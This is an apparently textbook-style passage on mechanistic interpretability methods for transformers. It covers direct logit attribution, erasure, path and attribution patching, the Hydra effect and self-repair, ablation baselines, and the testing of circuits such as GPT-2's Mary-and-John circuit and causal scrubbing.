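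If this account is right, the neurons should stop affecting the output once the divisor is fixed. In the original GPT-2 medium, replacing the activation of any of the three strongest confidence neurons with its mean increased the loss. In the version without LayerNorm, the same replacement had no effect. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened the neurons but did not disable them. They are a clear example of components that affect the output but that DLA for a logit difference can't detect.

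The altered models differ from the originals in other ways. They are overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, the average entropy of the predictions, which measures their uncertainty, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. In the original models, the vector at the first position is nearly ten times as long as those at other positions, and this difference largely disappears in the altered models. The share of attention heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell from 55% to 45%. An explanation of an altered model might therefore not apply to the original.

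Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching without running every experiment. On 480 prompts of the Mary-and-John type, the estimates were no more accurate without LayerNorm, which many researchers had blamed for the method's errors. For questions that involve later layers, the other nonlinear parts of the network seem to be the greater obstacle to accurate estimates.

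### Following the path of the sum

Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, account for normalisation without altering the model. They study VideoMamba, a video classifier that uses a recurrent state instead of attention to carry information along a sequence. Like a transformer, it has a residual stream and a final normalisation, so the same algebra applies, with the score of one class in place of the logit difference.

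In their view, a contribution that only lengthens the stream should get no credit, because it leaves the prediction unchanged. The gradient formula meets this requirement by removing the part of $w$ that points along the stream. In VideoMamba, the removed part was 32–44% as long as $w$. But a gradient is reliable only for small changes, and the median block (VideoMamba's equivalent of a layer) moved the stream by 24% of its length and the first block by 97%.

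Trędowicz and colleagues therefore average the gradient over the straight line along which a block moves the stream. If $r$ is the stream before the block and $m$ is the block's output, the averaged direction is

$$\bar g = \int_0^1 \nabla g(r + s\,m)\,ds, \qquad \bar g\cdot m = g(r+m) - g(r)$$

The second equation is exact by the fundamental theorem of calculus, so a block's total credit is the change in the logit lens reading from before the block to after it. The averaged direction is still useful because it divides this credit among the video patches that contributed to the block's output.

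In the worked example, suppose heads A and B form one attention layer and the MLP follows. The stream moves from $(1,0)$ to $(2,2)$ and then to $(2,4)$, and the lens readings are 1.41, 2.00 and 1.90. Crediting each layer with the change in the reading gives 0.59 for the attention layer and −0.10 for the MLP, while their DLA values are 0.95 and 0.63. Unlike DLA values, these credits depend on the order in which the layers write.

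Trędowicz and colleagues tested the directions by restoring or removing the highest-ranked parts of a video first and measuring how quickly the prediction improved or got worse. On the Kinetics-400 dataset, their combined score for ranking patches across space and time was 0.452 with the averaged direction, 0.439 with the gradient at the final state, and 0.414 with plain $w$. The gains were smaller on a second dataset, where plain $w$ ranked whole frames just as well. The method still assumes that later blocks pass a contribution along unchanged.

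IG-Lens, Nguyen's method for crediting layers, applies the same idea to probabilities. DLA values can't add up to a probability because softmax is nonlinear. If the worked example had only two possible tokens, the probability of the right one would rise from 0.80 to 0.88 after the attention layer and fall to 0.87 after the MLP, so the attention layer would get a credit of 0.08 and the MLP −0.01. Each credit is an integral of the gradient, as in READ.

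However, IG-Lens gives credit only to layers, not to individual heads, and the credits depend on which layers the user selects. Nguyen advises readers who want the total causal effect of a layer to use a decomposition like DLA instead. That advice seems mistaken, because DLA also leaves out a layer's effects through later layers. Measuring the total effect requires intervening on the running model.

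### When a later head erases what an earlier one wrote

None of these corrections helps if a later component removes an earlier one's output. Suppose a head in the first layer writes a vector $c$ that contributes 2.0 nats to the logit difference, and a later head reads $c$ and writes $-0.9c$, which contributes −1.8 nats. Both vectors are terms in the final sum, so DLA gives both heads large scores, although together they contribute only 0.2 nats.

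If we ignore changes in the divisor, removing the eraser would raise the logit difference by 1.8, as its DLA suggests. Removing the writer would lower it by only 0.2, because the eraser would have nothing left to cancel, so the writer's DLA is misleading. Erasure happens in an ordinary run, whereas in self-repair later components make up for an earlier one that a researcher has ablated.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of erasure in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers and eight attention heads per layer. To follow a component's output $b$ through the model, they measured how much of it a later vector $a$ contains:

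$$\text{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

This projection ratio is 1 if $a$ contains all of $b$, 0 if it contains none, and negative if $a$ points against $b$. On 300 samples of training text, the ratio between the stream and the output of one first-layer head was about 1 from when the head wrote to the stream until the end of the second layer. It fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention.

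Janiak and colleagues then compared the outputs of later components with that of the first-layer head. Six of the eight third-layer heads consistently wrote in the opposite direction. Together they removed a median of 90.7% of the first-layer head's output, and the middle half of the cases ranged from 70% to 113%.

The six heads might write in the opposite direction by coincidence, so the researchers tested whether their output depends on the writer's. They subtracted the writer's output from the input these heads use to compute their values and left everything else unchanged. This raised the projection ratio after the third layer's attention from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on V-composition with the writer.

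They also measured how this erasure affects DLA. At every position in 30 text samples, they computed DLA for the difference between the logits of the model's two most likely next tokens. For the erasing heads, they used only the part of the output that disappeared when the writer's output was missing. The DLA of this part had a correlation of −0.70 with the writer's DLA, and the fitted line had a slope of −0.61, so the erasers cancelled about 61% of the writer's apparent contribution on average. This doesn't show that the erasing heads have negative DLA overall, because the calculation includes only the part of their output that depends on the writer. The heads may also have other functions.

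Finally, Janiak and colleagues looked for prompts on which DLA would mislead. They chose four tokens whose unembedding vectors align with the writer's output and, for each, wrote a prompt that makes it the model's top prediction. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model gave "bottom" a log-probability 1.07 nats higher than "top", and DLA scored the writer's output as raising "bottom" relative to "top".

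When they replaced the writer's input with unrelated text, the writer's DLA hardly changed on any of the four prompts. The head therefore wasn't using the mention of "top" to predict "bottom". They repeated the test on the four heads with the highest DLA for each prompt, and the DLA of those heads changed greatly.

The argument that the writer head's contribution is spurious depends on both findings, that its DLA is constant across prompts and that later heads remove most of its output. A constant DLA alone would not be enough, because a head that favours "bottom" over "top" in every text would still affect the prediction if later heads left its output in place.

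These four prompts show that DLA can mislead, but the researchers selected them for that purpose, so they can't be used to estimate how often it does. The researchers also studied only one head in one small model. Elhage and colleagues had seen signs of erasure in the weights of other models, so erasure is probably not unique to this one.

Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging DLA over prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant preference for some tokens cancels out. They also recommend combining DLA with activation patching, which captures effects that pass through later components. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) combines the two, on the grounds that a linear attribution should overstate the effect of removing a component.

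Researchers often use attribution scores to count how many components account for 90% of a prediction. *Through the Looking Glass* also reports that different counting conventions changed this count by two to three orders of magnitude, even with the same predictions and attributions. Contributions of opposite sign make any such count fragile. For example, if three components contribute 5, −4 and 1, the total is 2, and the first component alone exceeds it.

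DLA gives little information about where a useful output came from because, as Gao and Gao note, it credits each nat to the last component that wrote it. If one head finds the answer and a later head copies it to the final position, the later head gets the credit. They therefore use patching to trace the answer back to its source.

### A different method under the same name

van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, reach a negative verdict on "direct logit attribution", but they use the term for something else. They study a transformer that reads numerical data and outputs a formula that fits them. For each component, they replace its activation with a reference value, run the model, and measure how much the logit of a symbol such as "sin" changes. This is single-component activation patching, which measures a total effect and involves no projection onto the unembedding.

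DLA in the strict sense would not be possible for the components they examined. Their model has an encoder that processes the data and a decoder that writes the formula, and they looked for circuits in the encoder. An encoder component doesn't write to the stream from which the decoder computes its logits, so it makes no direct contribution to them.

van Breda and Acar ranked the components by their individual effects. They then started from a model with every component patched and restored them one at a time, beginning with the largest effect. For "sin", restoring the first 50 brought no improvement, and the model needed almost all of its components before it performed adequately. Their own search method, which evaluates whole sets of components together, found a working circuit of 57.

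They conclude that direct logit attribution captures correlations and not causes. But patching is a causal intervention, so the result better supports the claim that the effects of single components don't show which components work together. It provides no evidence about the projection method that Elhage and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used.

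## Why removing a component does not do what its contribution suggests

The effect of ablating a component often differs from its DLA, because later components that read its output respond to the change.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

Suppose three components contribute to a logit difference, and ignore normalisation. In an ordinary run, A contributes 2 nats, B contributes 0.5 and C contributes 1. B and C both read A's output. Without it, B would contribute 2 and C would contribute nothing. The table shows what happens when A's output disappears from some or all of its routes to the logits:

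| Routes cut | A | B | C | Logit difference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 0 |
| A → logits | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −2 |
| A → B → logits | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | +1.5 |
| A → C → logits | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1.5 |

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) takes its definitions from the statistics of causal inference. The direct effect of removing A is the change in the output when every other component keeps its original value (−2 here). The total effect is the change when all later components respond (−1.5), and the indirect effect is the change through all routes except the direct one (+0.5). If only B read A's output, the logit difference would fall by just 0.5, because B would cancel most of the direct effect. If only C did, the logit difference would fall by 3, because C would amplify the direct effect.

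With a fixed divisor, a component's DLA is exactly the amount by which the logit falls through the direct route when the component's output is set to zero. If the output is instead replaced with the component's output on another prompt, the direct effect is the difference between the two DLA values. A component at an earlier token position has no direct effect on the next token, because its output can reach the final position only through a later attention head.

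The effects of the three routes add up to the total in this example because B and C respond separately. In a trained network the routes can interact, so their effects may not add up.

### Path patching

Ordinary ablation measures only the last row of the table. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to map the Mary-and-John circuit, measures single routes. To find how much A affects the output by changing B, one proceeds as follows:

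1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt, and save every component's output.
2. Run the original prompt again with A's output from the second prompt. Hold all other components before B at their original outputs, and record what B now writes.
3. Run the original prompt once more with A's own output back in place and B's output set to the recorded value. Let the components after B run normally.

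The change in the logit difference measures A's effect through its direct input to B, including how later components respond to B. Freezing those later components as well isolates the route from A through B to the logits. Changing only B's queries, keys or values separates the three kinds of composition.

The amount of computation grows with the number of routes, because each of GPT-2 small's 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers requires separate runs on every prompt.

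### Attribution patching

Patching whole components is already expensive when they are small. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and exact patching needs a separate run for each. Attribution patching estimates all the results at once:

$$\hat{I}(n) = (n' - n)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

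Here $n$ is an activation on the original prompt, $n'$ is the same activation on the other prompt, and $L$ is the logit difference. Two forward passes give $n$ and $n'$ for every component, and one backward pass gives all the gradients.

A gradient can fail to predict the effect of a large patch. Suppose an attention head can attend to two positions, and the first has a score 8 higher than the second, which gives it a weight of 0.9997. Patching in activations from another prompt makes the first score 2 lower than the second, which reduces the weight to 0.12. The weight changes by −0.88, but the gradient predicts a change of about −0.003, more than 250 times too small, because the softmax is almost flat at the starting point.

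Kramár and colleagues found that the gradient estimate missed the effects of many queries and keys in Pythia 12B, often where patching changed the attention weights greatly. To correct this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only from there on. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

A second failure occurs when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a component's direct effect is 2 and its indirect effect is −1.8, the total is 0.2. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% would reduce the estimated total to 0.02, and the component would look unimportant. The proposed fix repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through one layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. In one test, two of the three most serious misses it corrected were components whose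 direct effects were 5 and 12 times their total effects, which is consistent with this explanation. The third component had no direct effect, so that miss must have had another cause.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the error of attribution patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread between the true effects. Zhang and Wang trace the error mainly to how the network after the patched component responds. This fits Baroni and colleagues' finding that removing LayerNorm did not make the estimates more accurate.

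Their correction adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, $\frac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $\delta = n'-n$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, it reduced the error from 18% to 12%. When they divided the patch into five smaller steps, the error fell to 3%. In Pythia-410M, the single-step correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps brought it down to 18%.

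Such errors can change which heads appear in an explanation. One head in Wang and colleagues' circuit ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The ratio of the second-order term to the first helps identify unreliable estimates. In Pythia-410M, a threshold on this ratio caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large. Attribution patching is therefore best used to select candidates for exact patching, as Kramár and colleagues recommend.

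### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues compared direct and total effects in a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, built like DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". On each prompt they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at the last position with its output on another prompt, and averaged the effects over 15 such replacements. They measured the logit of the model's most likely token minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

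In most layers and on most prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. This was unexpected, because ablating a layer should also damage the later layers that depend on it, making the total effect at least as large as the direct one.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recalculated the direct contribution of every layer after each ablation. In their main example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 raised the answer's logit substantially more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. The combined response of all later layers was strongest when a middle layer was ablated, restoring about 70% of the lost logit.

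Part of this response came from MLP layers. Without ablation, many late MLPs lowered the logit of the most likely token. When an attention layer that promoted the token was ablated, they lowered it less. Changes in later attention layers accounted for more of the response after ablations at early layers, whereas at layer 23 almost all of it came from the MLPs.

Layer 23 was also where the direct effect best predicted the response, explaining 92% of its variance across prompts. *The Hydra Effect* attributes this to the Hydra effect, but by its own breakdown most of the response at that layer was reduced erasure, and no other attention layer took over. The figure also doesn't mean that the model recovered 92% of the loss, because a response can be perfectly predictable and still small.

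Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small, which contribute more when the name movers are ablated. They suggested that dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network, might be the cause. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for this behaviour, although it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

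### Self-repair on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single heads on The Pile, a large and varied text collection. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They tested several sizes of Pythia and GPT-2 as well as Llama-7B, using a million tokens for most models.

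Self-repair can be measured as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. In all the models tested, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest.

Some of it involved no later head or MLP, because removing a component can shrink the divisor in the final normalisation and so scale up what remains, as in the two-dimensional example in the previous section. This is likely for a head that strongly promotes the right token, because its output tends to point the same way as the rest of the residual stream. A 2% smaller divisor adds about 0.2 to a logit of 10, but only about 0.07 nats to the average logit difference in the Mary-and-John task.

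On average, the rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, a figure Rushing and Nanda treat as a rough indication. On many tokens it made up for more than the whole direct effect, and they limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% before averaging. They also describe the 30% as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity.

Much of the remaining repair came from a few MLP neurons. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the last layer offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Such neurons mostly lower the correct token's logit in an ordinary run, and lower it less after the ablation. Some attention heads act similarly on words that earlier heads have copied, which is known as copy suppression.

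This mechanism explains why repair is often incomplete. A neuron that normally cancels 70% of a head's contribution can make up for only 70% of the loss when the head is removed.

Self-repair also varied greatly from token to token. For some heads, the direct effect was not clearly related to how much ablation changed the logit. On some tokens, self-repair was larger than the head's direct effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction. The neurons that contributed to the repair varied too. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens tested. An average such as 30% or 70% therefore can't be used as a correction factor for a particular prompt.

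It is unclear why models compensate for removed components, since nobody ablates them in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks components, which would favour models that can compensate. Rushing and Nanda consider the idea that the residual stream holds an estimate of the answer and each layer reduces the remaining error. If an earlier head were removed, a later one would then reduce the error this left. In support of this idea, they found a head in GPT-2 medium that contributed less when they added its own output to its input. They also noticed no repair for previous-token and induction heads, which counts against the idea, though they call this observation anecdotal.

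### Zero, mean or another prompt

The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the component's output, because each replacement answers a different question.

Zero ablation, which sets a component's output to zero, can disrupt later layers even if that output carries no information about the prompt. The component may write much the same vector on every prompt, and later layers were trained with that vector present. Zero ablation can also reduce the norm of the residual stream more than other replacements do, so the final layer norm divides by a smaller number and scales up what remains. Rushing and Nanda found that zero-ablating one last-layer head in Pythia-160M often raised the correct token's logit even where the head's own output had been raising it. No later attention or MLP layer could respond to the change, so the rescaling alone caused the increase. For one head in GPT-2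 small, however, all three kinds of replacement changed the divisor by similar amounts.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over prompts. This tests whether the model needs the variation between prompts. The average may be a vector that the component never writes. Suppose a head writes 0 on half of all prompts and 2 on the other half, and a later neuron outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1. Under mean ablation, the neuron always receives 1 and outputs 0. Without ablation, it outputs 0 on half of the prompts and 1 on the other half, for an average of 0.5.

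Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt and averages the effects over many such replacements, which in this example gives the correct average of 0.5. It measures what happens when the component carries information about a different text. McGrath and colleagues prefer it because the component actually produces every value it inserts. But the resulting combination of activations may be one that no prompt could produce. For example, a head might signal that "John" is the repeated name while the rest of the network processes a sentence that repeats "Mary". Resampling therefore removes correct information and adds incorrect information, and either change may cause a drop in performance.

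It is also possible that any perturbation of the same size would have done as much damage as the ablation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) proposes testing this on a vision model by comparing an ablation with other perturbations of equal size at the same place.

### Two directions, two answers

Patching in opposite directions between two prompts can give different answers, and Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show how the results are related. Write $Y(\text{rest}, \text{component})$ for the logit difference, with $a$ for activations from the original prompt and $a'$ for those from the altered one:

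$$\begin{aligned}\text{loss from corrupting} &= Y(a,a) - Y(a,a')\\ \text{gain from restoring} &= Y(a',a) - Y(a',a')\end{aligned}$$

A component's effect can be measured while the rest of the network processes the original prompt or while it processes the altered one. The difference between the two measurements is the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. This interaction is zero if the later layers simply add the component's influence to the influence of everything that bypasses it.

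In GPT-2 small, the interaction is large. The altered prompts contained three different names. Restoring one name mover's original output raised the logit difference by 2.575, the highest score of any head. Corrupting the same head in the original run lowered it by only 0.294, ranking the head 12th. Someone who measured only the effect of corruption would badly underestimate what this head can do.

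Measuring only the gain from restoring a component causes the opposite problem. The duplicate-token and previous-token heads scored close to zero because their output is useful only to later heads that are also processing the original sentence. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) similarly proves, for a simplified model, that whether a patch is enough to change an answer and whether an ablation destroys it depend on different quantities, and that neither limits the other without further assumptions.

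The interaction is small when the two prompts are similar. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues only swapped the two names, the rankings from the two directions had a correlation of 0.92 in GPT-2 small. For the prompts with three names, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Similar prompts thus give more consistent results, but they also hide parts of the mechanism. With swapped names, neither direction ranked the circuit's induction heads in the top 26, although one of these heads ranked second when the altered prompts had no repeated name.

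In the same experiments, one backup head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were ablated, as expected from self-repair. But three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. These three heads may do the same job alongside the name movers.

Interactions between groups of heads can be even larger. Replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raised the logit difference when the circuit was intact, but shifted it towards the wrong name when the circuit's outputs were replaced.

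### Does a patch carry what it seems to carry?

A patch that moves the output towards another prompt's answer might have transferred the specific information under study or something broader. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, uses two controls to tell these apart. Suppose a prompt asks for the time two hours before 5:00, and the patch comes from a prompt that asks for the time two hours after 5:00. If the patch transfers the operation, the model should answer 7:00.

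A same-computation control takes the activation from another subtraction prompt. If this changes the scores as much as the original patch did, the original patch didn't specifically transfer addition. A same-answer control takes the activation from a prompt that requires a different computation but has the same answer, such as one asking for the time one hour after 2:00. This tests whether the patch transfers the operation or only something connected with the answer.

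Quirke applied the tests to heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers to time questions by 1.875 nats. Restoring the most important head's output while the model processed the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. A classifier could also identify the type of task from the selected heads. These results suggest that the head signals which operation the model should perform.

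Yet when Quirke moved the head's output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, less than the 1.338 rise from the same-computation control. The head evidently carries some information about the prompt that the model needs, but this test gives no evidence that the information is which operation to perform. In another Qwen head, directions related to choosing an item from an ordered list shifted the scores slightly, but same-answer controls shifted them by a similar amount.

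None of the heads Quirke tested transferred a computation cleanly, but the full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The method may also be too weak to detect some real transfers. A vector known to encode a comparison task raised accuracy from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task. Quirke tested the heads under this second, harder condition.

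Controls can also produce a positive result. In *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), patching one route through a transformer moved the answer towards the donor prompt's answer when the two prompts differed in the variable under test, but not when they differed in either of two other variables. This makes it much more likely that the route carries the tested variable, though the transfer was incomplete.

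Controls matter most in tasks with only two possible answers, because almost any disturbance can turn a wrong answer into a right one. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) replaced the residual stream at the last token in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 42 yes-or-no questions that the model had answered incorrectly. The stream from a matched question that the model could answer corrected 57.1% of the answers. The stream from a random question corrected 31.0%, so more than half of the apparent success did not depend on information from the matched question.

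### When DLA and ablation disagree

A mismatch between a component's DLA and the effect of ablating it is not an error in either measurement. DLA describes what the component wrote in the ordinary run, and ablation compares that run with a different one. Rushing and Nanda's accounting shows where the difference arises:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Delta D_{\text{ablated}} + \sum_{\text{later heads}}\Delta D + \sum_{\text{later MLPs}}\Delta D + \text{rescaling}$$

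This is an identity, because the rescaling term is defined as the remainder. It can't explain why a component responded, but it can help identify which explanations are worth testing. If most of the difference is rescaling, there may be no backup mechanism to find. If a component with a negative contribution moves towards zero, it was probably erasing some of the ablated head's output. A later head that contributed little before the ablation and a lot after it may be a backup. If later components contribute less after the ablation, they probably relied on the ablated component, and its DLA understates its importance.

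Path patching can confirm any of these explanations by changing only what the later component receives from the ablated one. Repeating the ablation with other reference values shows whether the later component's response depends on an unusual replacement value. If the response appears only with zero ablation, it is probably weak evidence about how the model normally works.

If the total effect of removing a component equals its direct effect, that is only weak evidence that the other components did not change, because their changes can cancel. In the first example, if B had gained 1 nat when A was removed, this would have exactly cancelled C's loss, and the total effect would have equalled the direct effect.

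A component with a small total effect may still be important in the ordinary run, because a later component may have compensated for its removal, and the model may not need a component even if its DLA is large. Rushing and Nanda think imperfect self-repair does limited harm when the goal is only to decide which components belong in a circuit, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out when their effects shrink. Components near the cut-off are the most likely to be misclassified, especially if self-repair affects some of them much more than others.

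## Testing a whole circuit

Measuring components one at a time doesn't show whether a set of them together explains a behaviour. The standard example of such a set, called a circuit, is the one Wang and colleagues found for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. It contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, each at a specific token position.

### The circuit for the Mary-and-John task

Wang and colleagues propose that the model identifies the names in the sentence, discards the repeated one and outputs the one that remains. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", seven classes of heads do this:

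| Class | Heads | Position | Mainly attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | "went" | first "John" | Mark "went" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | Signal that the name is repeated, and where |
| Induction heads | 4 | second "John" | "went" | Give the same signal by another route |
| Inhibition heads | 4 | final "to" | second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
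| Name movers | 3 | final "to" | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 8 | final "to" | varies | Replace the name movers after ablation |
| Negative name movers | 2 | final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by path patching, working backwards from the logits. The second prompt used the same template with three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. By changing only what each head sent to the logits, they found three heads that raised the logit difference (the name movers) and two that lowered it (the negative name movers). They let the MLPs respond to each change, so their "direct" effect includes routes through MLPs, which direct logit attribution (DLA) counts separately.

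The researchers measured what these heads write by projecting each head's output onto the unembedding vectors of the two names, which is DLA without the final normalisation. The more a head attended to a name, the more it wrote along that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81.

Wang and colleagues next looked for heads that act through the name movers. They patched the name movers' queries and found the inhibition heads. Patching the inhibition heads' values led them to the duplicate-token and induction heads, and patching the induction heads' keys led them to the previous-token heads.

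The inhibition heads pass on two pieces of information, the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from prompts in which one or both were wrong. Reversing the identity lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the position lowered it to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name. A simple sum fitted all six combinations they tried, with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

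$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$$

Each $S$ is 1 for the correct signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $S_{tok}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. So the model seems to avoid "John" mainly by the name's position. The induction heads also have an unusual role here, because they supply a position instead of copying a token.

The circuit's negative name movers are strange because they push the model away from the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads reduce loss when the model would otherwise be confidently wrong. Gao and Gao found heads in newer models that similarly push the model away from the most recent label in a list of examples.

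### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues define three criteria for a circuit. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ works normally and mean ablation replaces every other head's output with its mean. Each template has its own means, computed over prompts with three different names. These means preserve the information that a name should come next but remove the information about which name is repeated.

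Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone matches the performance of the full model $M$. The gap $|F(M)-F(C)|$ was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. This test leaves all the MLPs in place. When Wang and colleagues ablated every MLP after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the 26 heads can't perform the task by themselves.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms and needs only one of them to answer correctly. Either one would pass the faithfulness test. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar after the same heads are removed from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score should be small:

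$$|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$$

In the example, removing the known mechanism leaves an empty circuit, while the model still works.

The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the scores were small. They then searched for bad cases by repeatedly drawing ten random heads from the circuit and removing the one whose removal changed the circuit's performance most. This search produced a score of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. (The match with the 87% faithfulness figure is a coincidence.) The circuit therefore did worst on completeness. The sets it found mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing.

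Despite the high score, the circuit may include everything the model uses in an ordinary run, because other heads may start contributing only after the removal, as in self-repair. But the circuit can't be used to predict what the model will do when these heads are missing.

Minimality asks whether every head is needed. For each head $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other heads such that removing $v$ as well changes the result:

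$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\})) - F(C\setminus K)|$$

All 26 heads passed, but the threshold was low. Two backup heads changed the logit difference by only 0.04, about 1% of the original. Because the test uses the absolute value of the change, a head can also pass by making the circuit worse. With the other two name movers already removed, removing the third raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

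For comparison, Wang and colleagues tested a circuit of 13 heads that left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and a few others. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than that of the full circuit. It did worse than the full circuit on the completeness test when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes, so this test detected omissions that the faithfulness test missed. In the greedy search, however, the two circuits had similarly large scores.

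*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns similar criteria into statistical tests and applies them to six published circuits. One of them, which completes Python documentation strings, passed the minimality test. Removing 20% of the connections from two others had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

### Causal scrubbing

Wang and colleagues' criteria test which heads belong to a circuit, but they don't directly test what each head is supposed to compute. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a method that can test both. The researcher states the hypothesis as a graph of simple calculations and says which part of the model carries out each one. Under the hypothesis, the rest of the model is irrelevant.

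Redwood gives the example of a network that should output "true" if either of its first two input numbers is greater than 3. The hypothesis says that activation A represents whether the first number is greater than 3. If so, A's value on an input that starts with 5 should be interchangeable with its value on one that starts with 8. Causal scrubbing makes as many such exchanges as the hypothesis allows:

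1. Choose a reference input and start from the model's output.
2. For each part that the hypothesis calls relevant, choose a random input on which the claimed quantity has the same value. Compute the part for that input, treating everything that feeds into it in the same way.
3. For the parts that the hypothesis calls irrelevant, use activations from a random input.
4. Average the behaviour over many runs and compare it with that of the original model.

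If the hypothesis is right, the exchanges should not reduce the model's performance. More specific hypotheses allow more exchanges, so they usually score lower. For a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, two partial explanations recovered 88% and 84% of the performance, while an explanation that combined them recovered 72%.

Redwood's follow-up, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, applies the method to two induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. The test used texts ending in a token after which induction often helps. Feeding the induction heads an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the researchers measured how much of this 0.053 difference each hypothesis recovered.

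The first hypothesis was the textbook account, in which the queries and values come only from token embeddings, and the keys come only from what the previous-token head copies from the preceding position. It recovered 35%. The researchers then allowed more routes:

| Hypothesis | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
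| Add the average attention of all first-layer heads to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leave four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead, treat three of those heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

In every row, the combined result is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate results. The errors in the queries, keys and values therefore seem to compound, and an explanation can be poor as a whole even when each part looks good. The researchers preferred the last hypothesis to the one that recovered 91% because it is more specific. Even so, it mostly identifies the routes that matter and includes little about what the heads compute from them.

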